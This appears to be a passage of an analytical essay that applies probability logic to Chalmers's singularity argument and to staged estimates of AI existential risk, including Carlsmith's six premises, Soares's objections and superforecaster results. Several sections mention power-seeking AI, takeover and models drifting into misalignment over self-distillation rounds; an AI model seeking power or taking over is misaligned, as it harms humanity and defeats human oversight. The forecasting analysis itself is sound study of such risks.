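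On the strict reading, the example doesn't refute Chalmers's conclusion, because the argument doesn't cover futures with defeaters. The limits are motivational defeaters, the disasters are situational ones, and AI++ arrives in the 10 futures that have neither an early disaster nor limits that hold. On the default reading, the example makes the third premise false, so a world that deliberately stops at AI+ is a counterexample to the argument rather than a case outside its scope.

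The limits on AI that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would have an effect similar to the example's if governments and companies adopted them and stopped raising them. So would AI+ systems that declined to build successors. But reaching AI+ can also be evidence for the third premise. A world that reaches AI+ has not been stopped by a war or a ban, and if it got there by ignoring warnings, it may well keep ignoring them. This seems the likelier pattern if AI+ arrives soon, because companies have so far paused for weeks rather than years, and no law yet limits how capable AI may become. The third premise would then be more likely to hold in futures that reach AI+ than in a typical future.

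Chalmers suggests restricting his claim to systems with some property that allows each generation to build a successor with the same property, and this restriction could help with the later links. He has in mind the ability to design better systems. If the property also included wanting to build such successors, each generation would supply what the next step needed, and only outside interference could break the chain. Nobody knows whether AI+ systems would want this or pass the desire on, and a general argument about design ability can't show that they would.

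### How likely are the exceptions?

By design, none of these logics includes an estimate of how often a rule fails. *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults* (Neufeld and Poole, 2013) explains that defaults were a response to uncertainty in cases where nobody has numerical probabilities. Kraus and colleagues say that Cut involves "no loss of confidence" from one step to the next. That is reasonable when exceptions are negligible, as they are in Adams's logic, but not when we treat Chalmers's premises as forecasts, because the rough estimates given earlier put the chance of a defeater between 0.1 and 0.6.

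Conflicts between arguments can also be settled without regard to their length. Under one of Pollock's principles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the argument whose weakest step is stronger wins. An argument with a hundred uncertain steps can then beat one with two, as long as its weakest step is slightly stronger.

Lists of defeaters have the same problem. Kraus and colleagues accept a rule called And, which says that if A normally brings B and A normally brings C, then A normally brings both. Suppose a forecaster lists 100 independent defeaters, such as a particular kind of war or pandemic, and gives each a 1 per cent chance of occurring. Each one normally won't occur, so by using And repeatedly, she concludes that normally none will. But the chance that none occurs is only about 37 per cent.

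Pollock discusses a similar puzzle about a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, so it seems reasonable to conclude that it will, but one ticket must win. He answers that the arguments about the individual tickets defeat one another, so we should conclude only that each ticket is very *unlikely* to win. But this answer depends on knowing that some ticket will win. The forecaster doesn't know that some defeater will occur, so Pollock's answer doesn't stop her from concluding that none will.

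Other logicians have reintroduced probabilities. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* shows, for the rules that Kraus and colleagues share with Adams, how the range of probabilities for the premises determines the range for the conclusion. With Cut, two premises that each have a probability of 0.9 guarantee only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.81.

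## How do hedges add up over several premises?

Chalmers's argument has three premises, and the last one stands for a long series of smaller steps. How much the probability falls over these steps depends on whether they all share the same possible defeaters or each has different ones.

### The chain rule and Adams's bound

The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This is the chain rule. Any machine that counts as AI++ also counts as AI+ and as AI, so for Chalmers's argument the rule gives

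P(AI++) = P(AI) × P(AI+ | AI) × P(AI++ | AI+).

If each of the three factors is 0.8, multiplying them gives a forecast of about 0.51. This doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence between them.

Forecasters often know roughly how much they doubt each premise by itself, but not the conditional figures. Ernest Adams, whose logic of high probabilities appeared in the last section, found a limit that depends only on the separate doubts. If a claim's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. According to *Logic and Probability*, Patrick Suppes had proved this in 1966.

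Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the main step with two broken matches in a matchbox. One is 0.9 times as long as the box and the other 0.8 times. End to end they would measure 1.7 box lengths, so if both lie lengthwise inside the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths are the probabilities of two claims, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7. The uncertainty of the pair is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the two claims' uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2.

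The bound holds only if true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Edgington uses a tennis competition to illustrate an argument that lacks this guarantee. Someone can be 90 per cent sure that Mary will beat John and 80 per cent sure that John will beat Sue, and still consistently give Mary no chance against Sue. Chalmers's argument has the guarantee if we read "absent defeaters" as one strict condition.

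No better general guarantee exists. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine show that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If that sum is more than 1, the conclusion can have a probability of zero.

### One example with three answers

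Suppose that each of Chalmers's premises has a 20 per cent chance of meeting a defeater, that any defeater blocks the outcome for good, and that nothing else can block it. Imagine 100 equally likely futures.

If the defeaters are independent, 80 of 100 futures get past the first stage, 64 get past the second and about 51 reach AI++. If all three hedges refer to the same defeater, such as one world war, only 20 futures fail in total and 80 reach AI++. In the worst case, the defeaters never occur together, so each stage loses a different 20 futures and only 40 reach AI++, the minimum that Adams's bound allows.

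| How the defeaters are related | P(AI) | P(AI+ given AI) | P(AI++ given AI+) | P(AI++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| One shared defeater | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Never together | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

A forecaster who says "20 per cent" has to know what it is a percentage of. If she means that a fifth of the futures that reach a stage go no further, the answer is 0.51, and she doesn't need to decide whether the doubts are independent. If she estimated each doubt over all futures, she does have to choose between the rows. Adams and Levine noticed the same difference. They restricted their theorem to plain factual premises and remarked that with conditional ones, a product of probabilities can sometimes replace the sum of uncertainties.

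### War, bans, chips and alignment

War is nearly a shared defeater if the stages arrive close together. If AI, AI+ and AI++ would all arrive within ten years, one war could stop all three, so a forecaster should count it once. If the stages are forty years apart, each has its own risk of war, and those risks are closer to independent.

A global ban is harder to classify. A treaty signed before human-level AI and then enforced would block every stage, so it is a shared defeater. But fear of AI may grow as AI improves, and governments that allowed AI+ may later ban AI++. A limit like the one Altman and Brockman proposed could also stop only the last stage. Bans of this kind stop different futures at different stages, which moves the total towards the worst case.

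Chip shortages tend to be nested, at least when an outside event such as an earthquake causes them. If later stages need more chips, a shortage that blocks AI also blocks AI+ and AI++. Suppose a shortage would block AI in 5 futures out of 100, AI+ in those 5 and 7 more, and AI++ in those 12 and 8 more. The total loss is 20 futures, not the 37 we would get by adding 5, 12 and 20, because the 20 already include the others.

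A flaw in alignment might not be a defeater. An AI+ system that wrecked the economy would stop research, and so would one that refused to build successors, but one that sought power might build AI++ sooner. The flaws that stop research are unlikely to be independent across models, since developers use much the same methods for each model and may train new models on the output of old ones. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that aligned models became misaligned over several rounds of training that began with their own safe output. The experiments covered only two families of fairly small models, and the proposed cause is unconfirmed. But if larger models behave in the same way, passing an alignment test in one generation is weak evidence that later generations are aligned. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large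 Models* (2026) says that when a system revises the process that selects its successors, developers must recheck every earlier guarantee.

### What follows from reaching a stage

Reaching one stage is evidence about the next, as the last section noted, and it can lower the risk of a defeater there. Suppose half of all possible worlds are stable, with a 5 per cent chance of a defeater at each stage, and half are fragile, with a 35 per cent chance. The average risk at the first stage is 20 per cent. More fragile worlds than stable ones fail there, so the average risk among the remaining worlds is 17 per cent at the second stage and, after further failures, 15 per cent at the third. About 57 per cent of worlds get through all three stages, compared with 51 per cent if every world had a 20 per cent risk at each stage.

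The risk can also rise. Suppose instead that half of the worlds are cautious and half are reckless. Cautious worlds have a 35 per cent chance of deciding to stop before AI, and reckless ones have a 5 per cent chance. After AI, the main danger is an accident, with a 35 per cent chance in reckless worlds and 5 per cent in cautious ones. The average second-stage risk across all worlds is again 20 per cent. But most worlds that reach AI are reckless, so the average among the worlds that reach AI is about 23 per cent.

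Both effects are probably at work now. The record so far makes it seem somewhat less likely that a war or a ban will stop AI, but a world that got here with so little restraint may be more prone to accidents.

### A hundred generations

The third premise contains a much longer chain than the other two. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and argues that each AIₙ will, absent defeaters, build a significantly more intelligent AIₙ₊₁. The "absent defeaters" condition therefore applies again at every generation, up to the limit of 100 that he gives as an example.

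If each of 100 generations has an independent 1 per cent chance of meeting a defeater, the chance that all of them succeed is about 37 per cent, as it was for the list of 100 defeaters in the last section. If they all share a single defeater, which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance is 99 per cent. In the worst case, no two of the defeaters can occur together, so their chances add up to 100 per cent and the chance that every generation succeeds is zero.

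As with yearly risks, the chance of success is higher if nobody knows the true rate. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 per cent, so that low rates are more likely than high ones, the chance of getting through t generations is 1 / (1 + 0.01t). For 100 generations that is 50 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the rate is known to be 1 per cent. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives a formula of this kind for people who don't know the risk of losing a future reward.

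Chalmers's figure of 100 is only an illustration, and the number of generations depends on how much each one improves. If AI++ has to be a hundred times as intelligent as people, it would take 49 generations of 10 per cent gains to get there. With a 1 per cent risk in each generation, 61 per cent of runs would finish. If each generation were instead twice as intelligent as the last, seven would be enough, and 93 per cent of runs would finish at the same risk per generation.

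We should be suspicious of assigning a fixed risk to each generation, because a company that releases one big improvement as five small versions hasn't made a disaster five times as likely.

### Risk by the step and risk by the year

One reply on Chalmers's behalf is that the risk of a defeater depends on how much time passes, not on how many generations of machines engineers build. A world war, for example, is no more likely in a given year because engineers finish three generations instead of one. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, engineers have a 37 per cent chance of finishing 100 generations when each takes a year, and a 92 per cent chance when each takes a month.

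Chalmers expects the later steps to be fast, because AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. He quotes an extreme version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the machines do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers says physics rules out an infinite series, but the example shows why it matters whether the risk of interruption is counted per doubling or per year. A 1 per cent risk per doubling makes an interruption certain eventually, while a 1 per cent risk per year adds up to about 4 per cent over the four years.

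Bostrom calls the two kinds state risk and step risk. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a state risk grows with the time spent in a situation, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation and doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

So the reply works for wars, earthquakes and most other outside events, but not for a flaw that appears when a machine reaches a new level of ability, however quickly it gets there. The reply partly works for bans. Each new ability may cause alarm, but legislators need time to act on it, and fast steps may leave them too little.

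*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) both model the risk of an AI catastrophe as the sum of state risk and step risk. Their main scenarios assume that development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, with the two kinds of risk contributing equally. (Not every catastrophe would stop research.) The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so 75 per cent corresponds to an H of about 1.39. If development went twice as fast and nothing else changed, the state half of H would halve and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 65 per cent. At unlimited speed, only the step half of H would remain, and the chance would still be 50 per cent.

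But safety researchers would also have less time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, one year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A pause stops the step risk while it lasts, and the state risk from existing systems continues but shrinks as researchers learn more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) are more favourable to speed, arguing in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological growth usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. They make exceptions for extremely bad policy and for cases where speed itself adds to the danger, and the second exception may well apply to AI.

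### When a premise fails but the conclusion is true

If one premise fails, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Chalmers mentions several other routes to it. People might enhance their own brains with implants, and he counts a person with enough of them as artificial, so AI+ could arrive even if nobody improved on a human-level machine. A program well below human level might start the series if it was good enough at improving itself. Speed could also make up for a limit on intelligence. In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in the five years of the Manhattan Project, and thinks it would be very close to AI++.

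The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that a gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++.

The chain-rule product is exactly P(AI++) if P(AI+ | AI) covers every way of getting to AI+. If that term covers only the route in Chalmers's argument, the product is a minimum, and a forecaster has to add the chance of reaching AI++ in some other way.

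A premise can also be supported by several arguments. Chalmers supports his first premise with arguments from brain emulation and from evolution, and points out that one sound argument is enough. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of being unsound. A refined version of Adams's bound counts only half of each argument's uncertainty, because the premise loses its support only if both fail. The bound on the chance that both fail is then 0.1 + 0.1, or 20 per cent, so in the worst case the second argument adds nothing. If the two were independent, that chance would be 4 per cent. The true figure is probably between these, since both arguments depend on human intelligence being the product of mechanical processes.

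Competing companies are alternatives in the same way. If three companies could each build AI++, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being stopped by a defeater, all three will stop in fewer than 1 per cent of futures. If they share the defeater, all three will stop in 20 per cent. Shared defeaters therefore make it more likely that every step in a chain succeeds, but less likely that at least one of several alternatives does. A pause at one company hardly affects Chalmers's conclusion, but a war between the countries where all the companies work could defeat it.

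Some defeaters are also temporary. If a worldwide ban has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. Chalmers has this in mind when he doubts that prevention could work indefinitely, and his deadline of centuries leaves time for AI development to start again. Even without a defeater, the first premise could fail because human-level AI arrives twenty years too late, but AI++ might still arrive within the extra century that the conclusion allows.

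### Lotteries and prefaces

Two old puzzles involve the same loss of probability. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, which Pollock discusses, someone expects each ticket to lose but knows that one will win. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author has checked and believes every statement in a book, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. The author seems as reasonable as the person in the lottery, though each holds beliefs that cannot all be true.

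Edgington's solution is to work with degrees of belief instead of treating each claim as simply believed or disbelieved. If we are nearly certain of each of two claims, we can be almost as confident that both are true. With a hundred such claims, the small uncertainties can add up until we have no confidence that all of them are true.

The puzzles also match the patterns in the earlier example. In a lottery with 100 tickets, each has a 99 per cent chance of losing, but they cannot all lose. This is the worst case, because exactly one ticket wins and so the failures never occur together. In a book of 100 independent statements, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 37 per cent. If the author had copied all 100 from one source that was 99 per cent likely to be entirely right and otherwise entirely wrong, the chance would be 99 per cent. Someone who accepts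 each generation in Chalmers's third premise and then concludes that AI++ will arrive is like an author who announces that the book has no mistakes.

The author can make the safer claim that most of the book is true. Adams and Levine illustrate the difference with a telephone survey in which 1,000 people say they are Democrats and each answer has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. There is no guarantee at all that every answer is right, but the chance that 900 or fewer are Democrats is at most 20 per cent, however the errors are related.

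Chalmers can't argue in quite the same way, because a failure in one generation prevents all the later ones. He could still make a weaker claim. If each generation carries an independent 1 per cent risk of failure, there is a 74 per cent chance of getting through at least 30 of the 100 generations, and machines of the 30th generation could already be far more capable than any human.

### The full argument in numbers

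A forecast for AI++ within the next century or two needs three kinds of input: the chance that people and machines will have the necessary capacities, the chance that no defeater stops them from using those capacities, and the chance of reaching AI++ in time despite a defeater. The main values below are judgements, chosen partly to fit the rough estimates of defeaters given earlier. The last column shows how the forecast changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their main values.

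| Input | Main value | Range | P(AI++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI | 0.98 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| If so, AI can be extended to AI+ | 0.95 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| If so, the proportionality thesis holds as far as AI++ | 0.70 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Years to AI++ if nothing stops it | 20 | 50 to 10 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| War, shortage or other outside defeater, per year | 0.5% | 1% to 0.3% | 0.47 to 0.51 |
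| Ban or loss of interest, once for all stages | 20% | 40% to 5% | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Accident that ends research, per generation (49 generations) | 0.2% | 1% to 0.02% | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| AI++ still arrives in time after a defeater | 0.30 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.58 |

With the main values, the capacities have a joint probability of 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.65. The chance of no defeater is 0.995^20 × 0.80 × 0.998^49, or 0.66. A defeater therefore occurs in 34 per cent of cases, and AI++ survives 30 per cent of those. The forecast is

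P(AI++) = 0.65 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.30) = 0.49.

The calculation treats a ban as one shared defeater. A forecaster who applied the same 20 per cent separately to AI, AI+ and AI++ would get 0.39, which is ten percentage points too low.

Given these ranges, the proportionality thesis matters most. Its range is wide because people disagree about it so much, but even if all the ranges were equally wide, it would matter more than the other probabilities that apply only once. Raising it by ten percentage points adds about seven points to the forecast, while lowering the chance of a ban by ten points adds about four. A one-point change in the yearly or per-generation risk affects the forecast much more than the same change in these probabilities, because those risks apply many times over, but their ranges are far narrower. Chalmers suspected that the success of his arguments would depend largely on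 the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

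## Does splitting an argument into stages bias the estimate?

The forecast for AI++ in the last section came from multiplying several probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2016 that people who do this often get a figure that is much too low, and called the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". Many low estimates of AI risk come from multiplying stages, so if he is right, some may be low only because of the method.

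### Six stages to a nomination

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, which the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best an even chance at each stage, and six even chances multiply to about 1.6 per cent.

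By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. On Silver's figures he had a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky thinks the most important error in such forecasts is weak conditioning, or judging a stage without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The forecaster who pictured today's world with only AI+ added made this mistake. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten most of his rivals. Even people who know about this error find it hard to avoid, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than living through one.

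An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in August 2015 there was an 80 per cent chance that Trump was a passing fad, with a 40 per cent chance of surviving each stage. Otherwise he was a strong candidate, and his chance at each stage was 90 per cent. His overall chance of surviving the first stage is 50 per cent. Fads usually fail early, so if Trump has passed four stages, he is probably a strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 72 per cent, close to the market price. At the start, his chance of passing all six is 11 per cent, seven times the result of multiplying six 50 per cent chances.

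The other two errors Yudkowsky identifies are ignoring alternative routes to the outcome and choosing middling probabilities. If there is another route, not every listed stage has to happen, though he doesn't think this error did much harm to Silver's forecast. People make the second error because they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. A forecaster who never goes above 80 per cent for any stage can't get past 26 per cent with six stages, or 11 per cent with ten, however likely the event is. Anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can therefore keep adding stages. The market price in March implied something like a 90 per cent chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80 per cent chance that he would then win the convention. Yudkowsky points out that those figures would have sounded very overconfident without a market to back them.

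Trump's win doesn't show that 2 per cent was a bad forecast, since events with a 2 per cent chance do happen. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable in 2015. By March, the traders knew that Trump had passed four stages, but they had also seen months of polls and watched his rivals drop out, so poor conditioning can't explain the whole gap between 25 and 74 per cent.

### Is it a fallacy?

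The chain rule is a theorem of probability, so multiplying the stages' conditional probabilities can't itself be the mistake. Yudkowsky criticizes the numbers people put in and the treatment of optional stages as necessary. One commenter on his post objected that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" lets critics dismiss an estimate merely for having stages, without showing that any of the numbers are wrong.

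Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that all his probabilities were conditional, as he had said in a footnote. He left out alternative routes because he thinks there is only one likely way for cryonics to work, which is to scan the frozen brain and run it as a simulation. He puts the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1 per cent because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are so toxic. He also denies that he was looking for reasons to be sceptical. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had set a probability above which he would sign up.

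He admits that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave cryonics a 75 per cent chance of failing for reasons he hadn't named. The experiments with car mechanics suggested that people usually give a single catch-all too little weight, but a catch-all at every stage can easily add up to too much.

Kaufman also concedes that it is very hard to imagine and absorb several surprises in a row. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post shows why, using Kaufman's estimates, which gave about a 3 per cent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, and that would make most of the later failures less likely. Kaufman had about thirty probabilities to adjust, and nobody can search for explanations like this that many times.

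Kaufman still thinks the method is good. It makes people think through the steps, which helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. His best example of success is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of visitors will click on an advert, what share of those will register and what share of those will pay, then multiplies the shares. The result isn't perfect, but he says it is much better than guessing the final figure.

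Funnels avoid Yudkowsky's errors, though, because businesses can measure each step. The share of registered users who pay is already a conditional probability, so nobody has to imagine what those users are like. AI forecasters have no such records and must judge every conditional probability themselves, and the errors arise in those judgements.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known staged estimate of AI risk. It covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help them. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, and all the premises concern events before 2070. The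 last column comes from a later study of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
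| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on these numbers. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Small increases in several premises can double the product of all six. For example, raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent doubles it, though none rises by more than 12 points.

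He also discussed problems with his own method. He might fail to imagine properly what he would believe if the earlier premises came true. The product of the probabilities might depend on how many premises he chose to list. And the conclusion could be true even if a premise were false, for example if somebody built dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Because of this last problem he called the product a lower bound, though he would add only a percentage point or two for the routes his premises left out. But he noted that using very few premises, or guessing the probability of the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go wrong.

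As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. He also restated it in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95 per cent. But he had deliberately made his answers consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number of stages made no difference.

The first premise now looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021. If Lifland and colleagues' forecasts for 2027 are roughly right, it will come true about four decades early. Setting it to 100 per cent without changing the others would raise the product to 8 per cent, but this may be the mistake that Yudkowsky describes. Someone who gave that premise 65 per cent and then saw it come true so soon would have learned that AI was moving much faster than they had thought, which leaves less time to solve alignment or prepare for accidents. However,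 this year's pauses suggest that companies respond to alarming incidents at least a little, which supports lower probabilities for the premises about damage and loss of power.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, reviewed Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate and thought it far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean, and Soares worries that the number of stages produced it.

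Soares also tested himself for the effect he had just warned about. His quick answers to the three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. His answers to the six-premise version multiplied to 69 per cent, and he believed the effect caused the eight-point drop. These are one person's quick guesses, rounded to the nearest 5 per cent. The drop is also small compared with the gap between his 77 per cent and Carlsmith's 5 per cent, so most of their disagreement is about AI rather than how the argument is split.

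His more interesting objection is that Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on several things all happening, while survival needed only one of them to fail. Restating the argument in terms of survival doesn't change this. If people assign a 50% chance to each of six ways to escape, the probability of survival comes out at 63 in 64, simply because there are six.

Soares thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several things to be true at once. In his illustration, humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment must be fairly easy, and researchers must be competent and take alignment seriously. If someone gives these conditions middling probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, multiplying them makes survival only 22.5 per cent likely, so catastrophe looks likely.

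Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, since a less competent group of researchers might still solve a fairly easy problem. He also thinks arguments differ in how many separate things they require. The prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be eaten by a shark while lightning strikes you requires three unlikely events. "AI arrives, alignment is hard, and we fail to solve it" also seems to him to require at least three claims, and people can reasonably doubt each for different reasons. If one hidden fact links the stages, he would make that fact a premise. In Silver's case, it might have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner".

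This seems the right way to handle weak conditioning, but it doesn't settle which side should have the long list. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, had a related worry. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares the problem to a board game in which players plan for positions from which they expect to win. The world has to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that takes over, which may be hard with many companies and countries involved. One company's system behaving well isn't enough. People who ask only whether a particular system will cause a catastrophe can easily miss this. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30 per cent.

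Not all of Carlsmith's reviewers drifted towards middling probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from Soares's 77 per cent or more down to Thorstad's 0.00002 per cent. Thorstad gave the alignment premise 0.1 per cent and the loss of human power 0.5 per cent.

Those who gave a high figure for one premise also tended to give high figures for the others. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a higher figure than Carlsmith for all six premises, and Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gave a higher figure for none. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 per cent and Garfinkel's to 0.4 per cent, so a reader who thinks each equally likely to be right should settle on 22 per cent. If she instead averages their answers premise by premise and multiplies the averages, she gets only 8 per cent, because this method leaves out the fact that if Kokotajlo is right about one premise, he is probably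 right about the others.

### What the superforecasters said

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probabilities of the same six premises. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's answers, and gave final forecasts in May 2023. Their median answers, in the last column of the table above, were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and much lower for the other three.

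Good Judgment also asked for the probability that all six premises were true. The median answer was 1 per cent, about five times the 0.2 per cent that comes from multiplying the six medians. We would expect this gap if splitting the question pushed the answer down.

But multiplying medians can produce a gap like this even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two premises. Ann gives 90 and 20 per cent, Ben gives 20 and 90, and Cal gives 20 and 20. Multiplying each person's answers gives 18, 18 and 4 per cent, so the median product is 18 per cent. The median for each premise is 20 per cent, and multiplying those medians gives only 4 per cent. If Cal had given 90 and 90, the product of the medians would be 81 per cent and the median product would still be 18, so the gap can go either way. A fair test would compare each person's overall estimate with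 the product of their own answers, leaving out anyone who got their overall estimate by multiplying.

Separate questions produced a higher figure still. The superforecasters gave a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6 per cent chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4 per cent. In the six-premise version, the overall estimate was 1 per cent, and the first premise, that Carlsmith's systems become possible, was given 80 per cent. Together these imply a risk of only about 1.3 per cent if the first premise holds.

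The two questions differ in several ways, most of which would make the answer to the AGI question higher. It allows 130 more years for the catastrophe to happen, and it doesn't require every one of Carlsmith's premises. The superforecasters also gave AGI half the chance of arriving by 2070 that they gave Carlsmith's systems, so they evidently thought it harder to build, and a world with AGI probably has more powerful AI. These differences could account for the whole gap between 1.3 and 6 per cent. The study is compatible with a bias from splitting, and is perhaps slight evidence of one, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the bias.

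Splitting the argument into stages also can't explain most of the disagreement with Carlsmith, because even the superforecasters' direct estimate was a fifth of his original one. Part of the gap comes from the last premise, which they gave 40 per cent and he gave 95. That premise depends as much on ethics as on forecasting. Carlsmith didn't lower his estimate much in response, mainly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him.

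### People also overrate conjunctions

Psychologists have good evidence of an error in the opposite direction. In 1973 Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice of bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90 per cent were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is only 48 per cent. They seem to have started from 90 per cent and not come down far enough. They also preferred the 50 per cent bet to one on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red, which has a 52 per cent chance of winning.

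Ten years later, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an even simpler mistake, the conjunction fallacy. They told students about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. About 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made a similar mistake in 1982. Those who estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States would then break off relations with the Soviet Union gave a higher figure than those who estimated only the chance that relations would be broken off.

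These results are a good reason to split an argument up. A detailed story about an AI takeover may seem likely because it is coherent, and asking about each step reminds people how many things have to happen. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this point in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The blogger accepts that splitting an argument into stages can mislead, but says people also forget to multiply the probabilities of the steps, so errors are possible in both directions. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, quotes and criticises the review.

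The experiments don't refute Yudkowsky, though. Bar-Hillel told people the exact chance of each draw, and the draws were independent, so people didn't have to estimate the probability of any stage or condition it on earlier ones. They misjudged only the probability of the whole sequence. The errors Yudkowsky describes arise when people have to estimate the probability of each stage themselves. Both kinds of error can occur, in which case a direct estimate of a long argument's probability will tend to be too high and a product of stage estimates too low.

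### Four ways to survive

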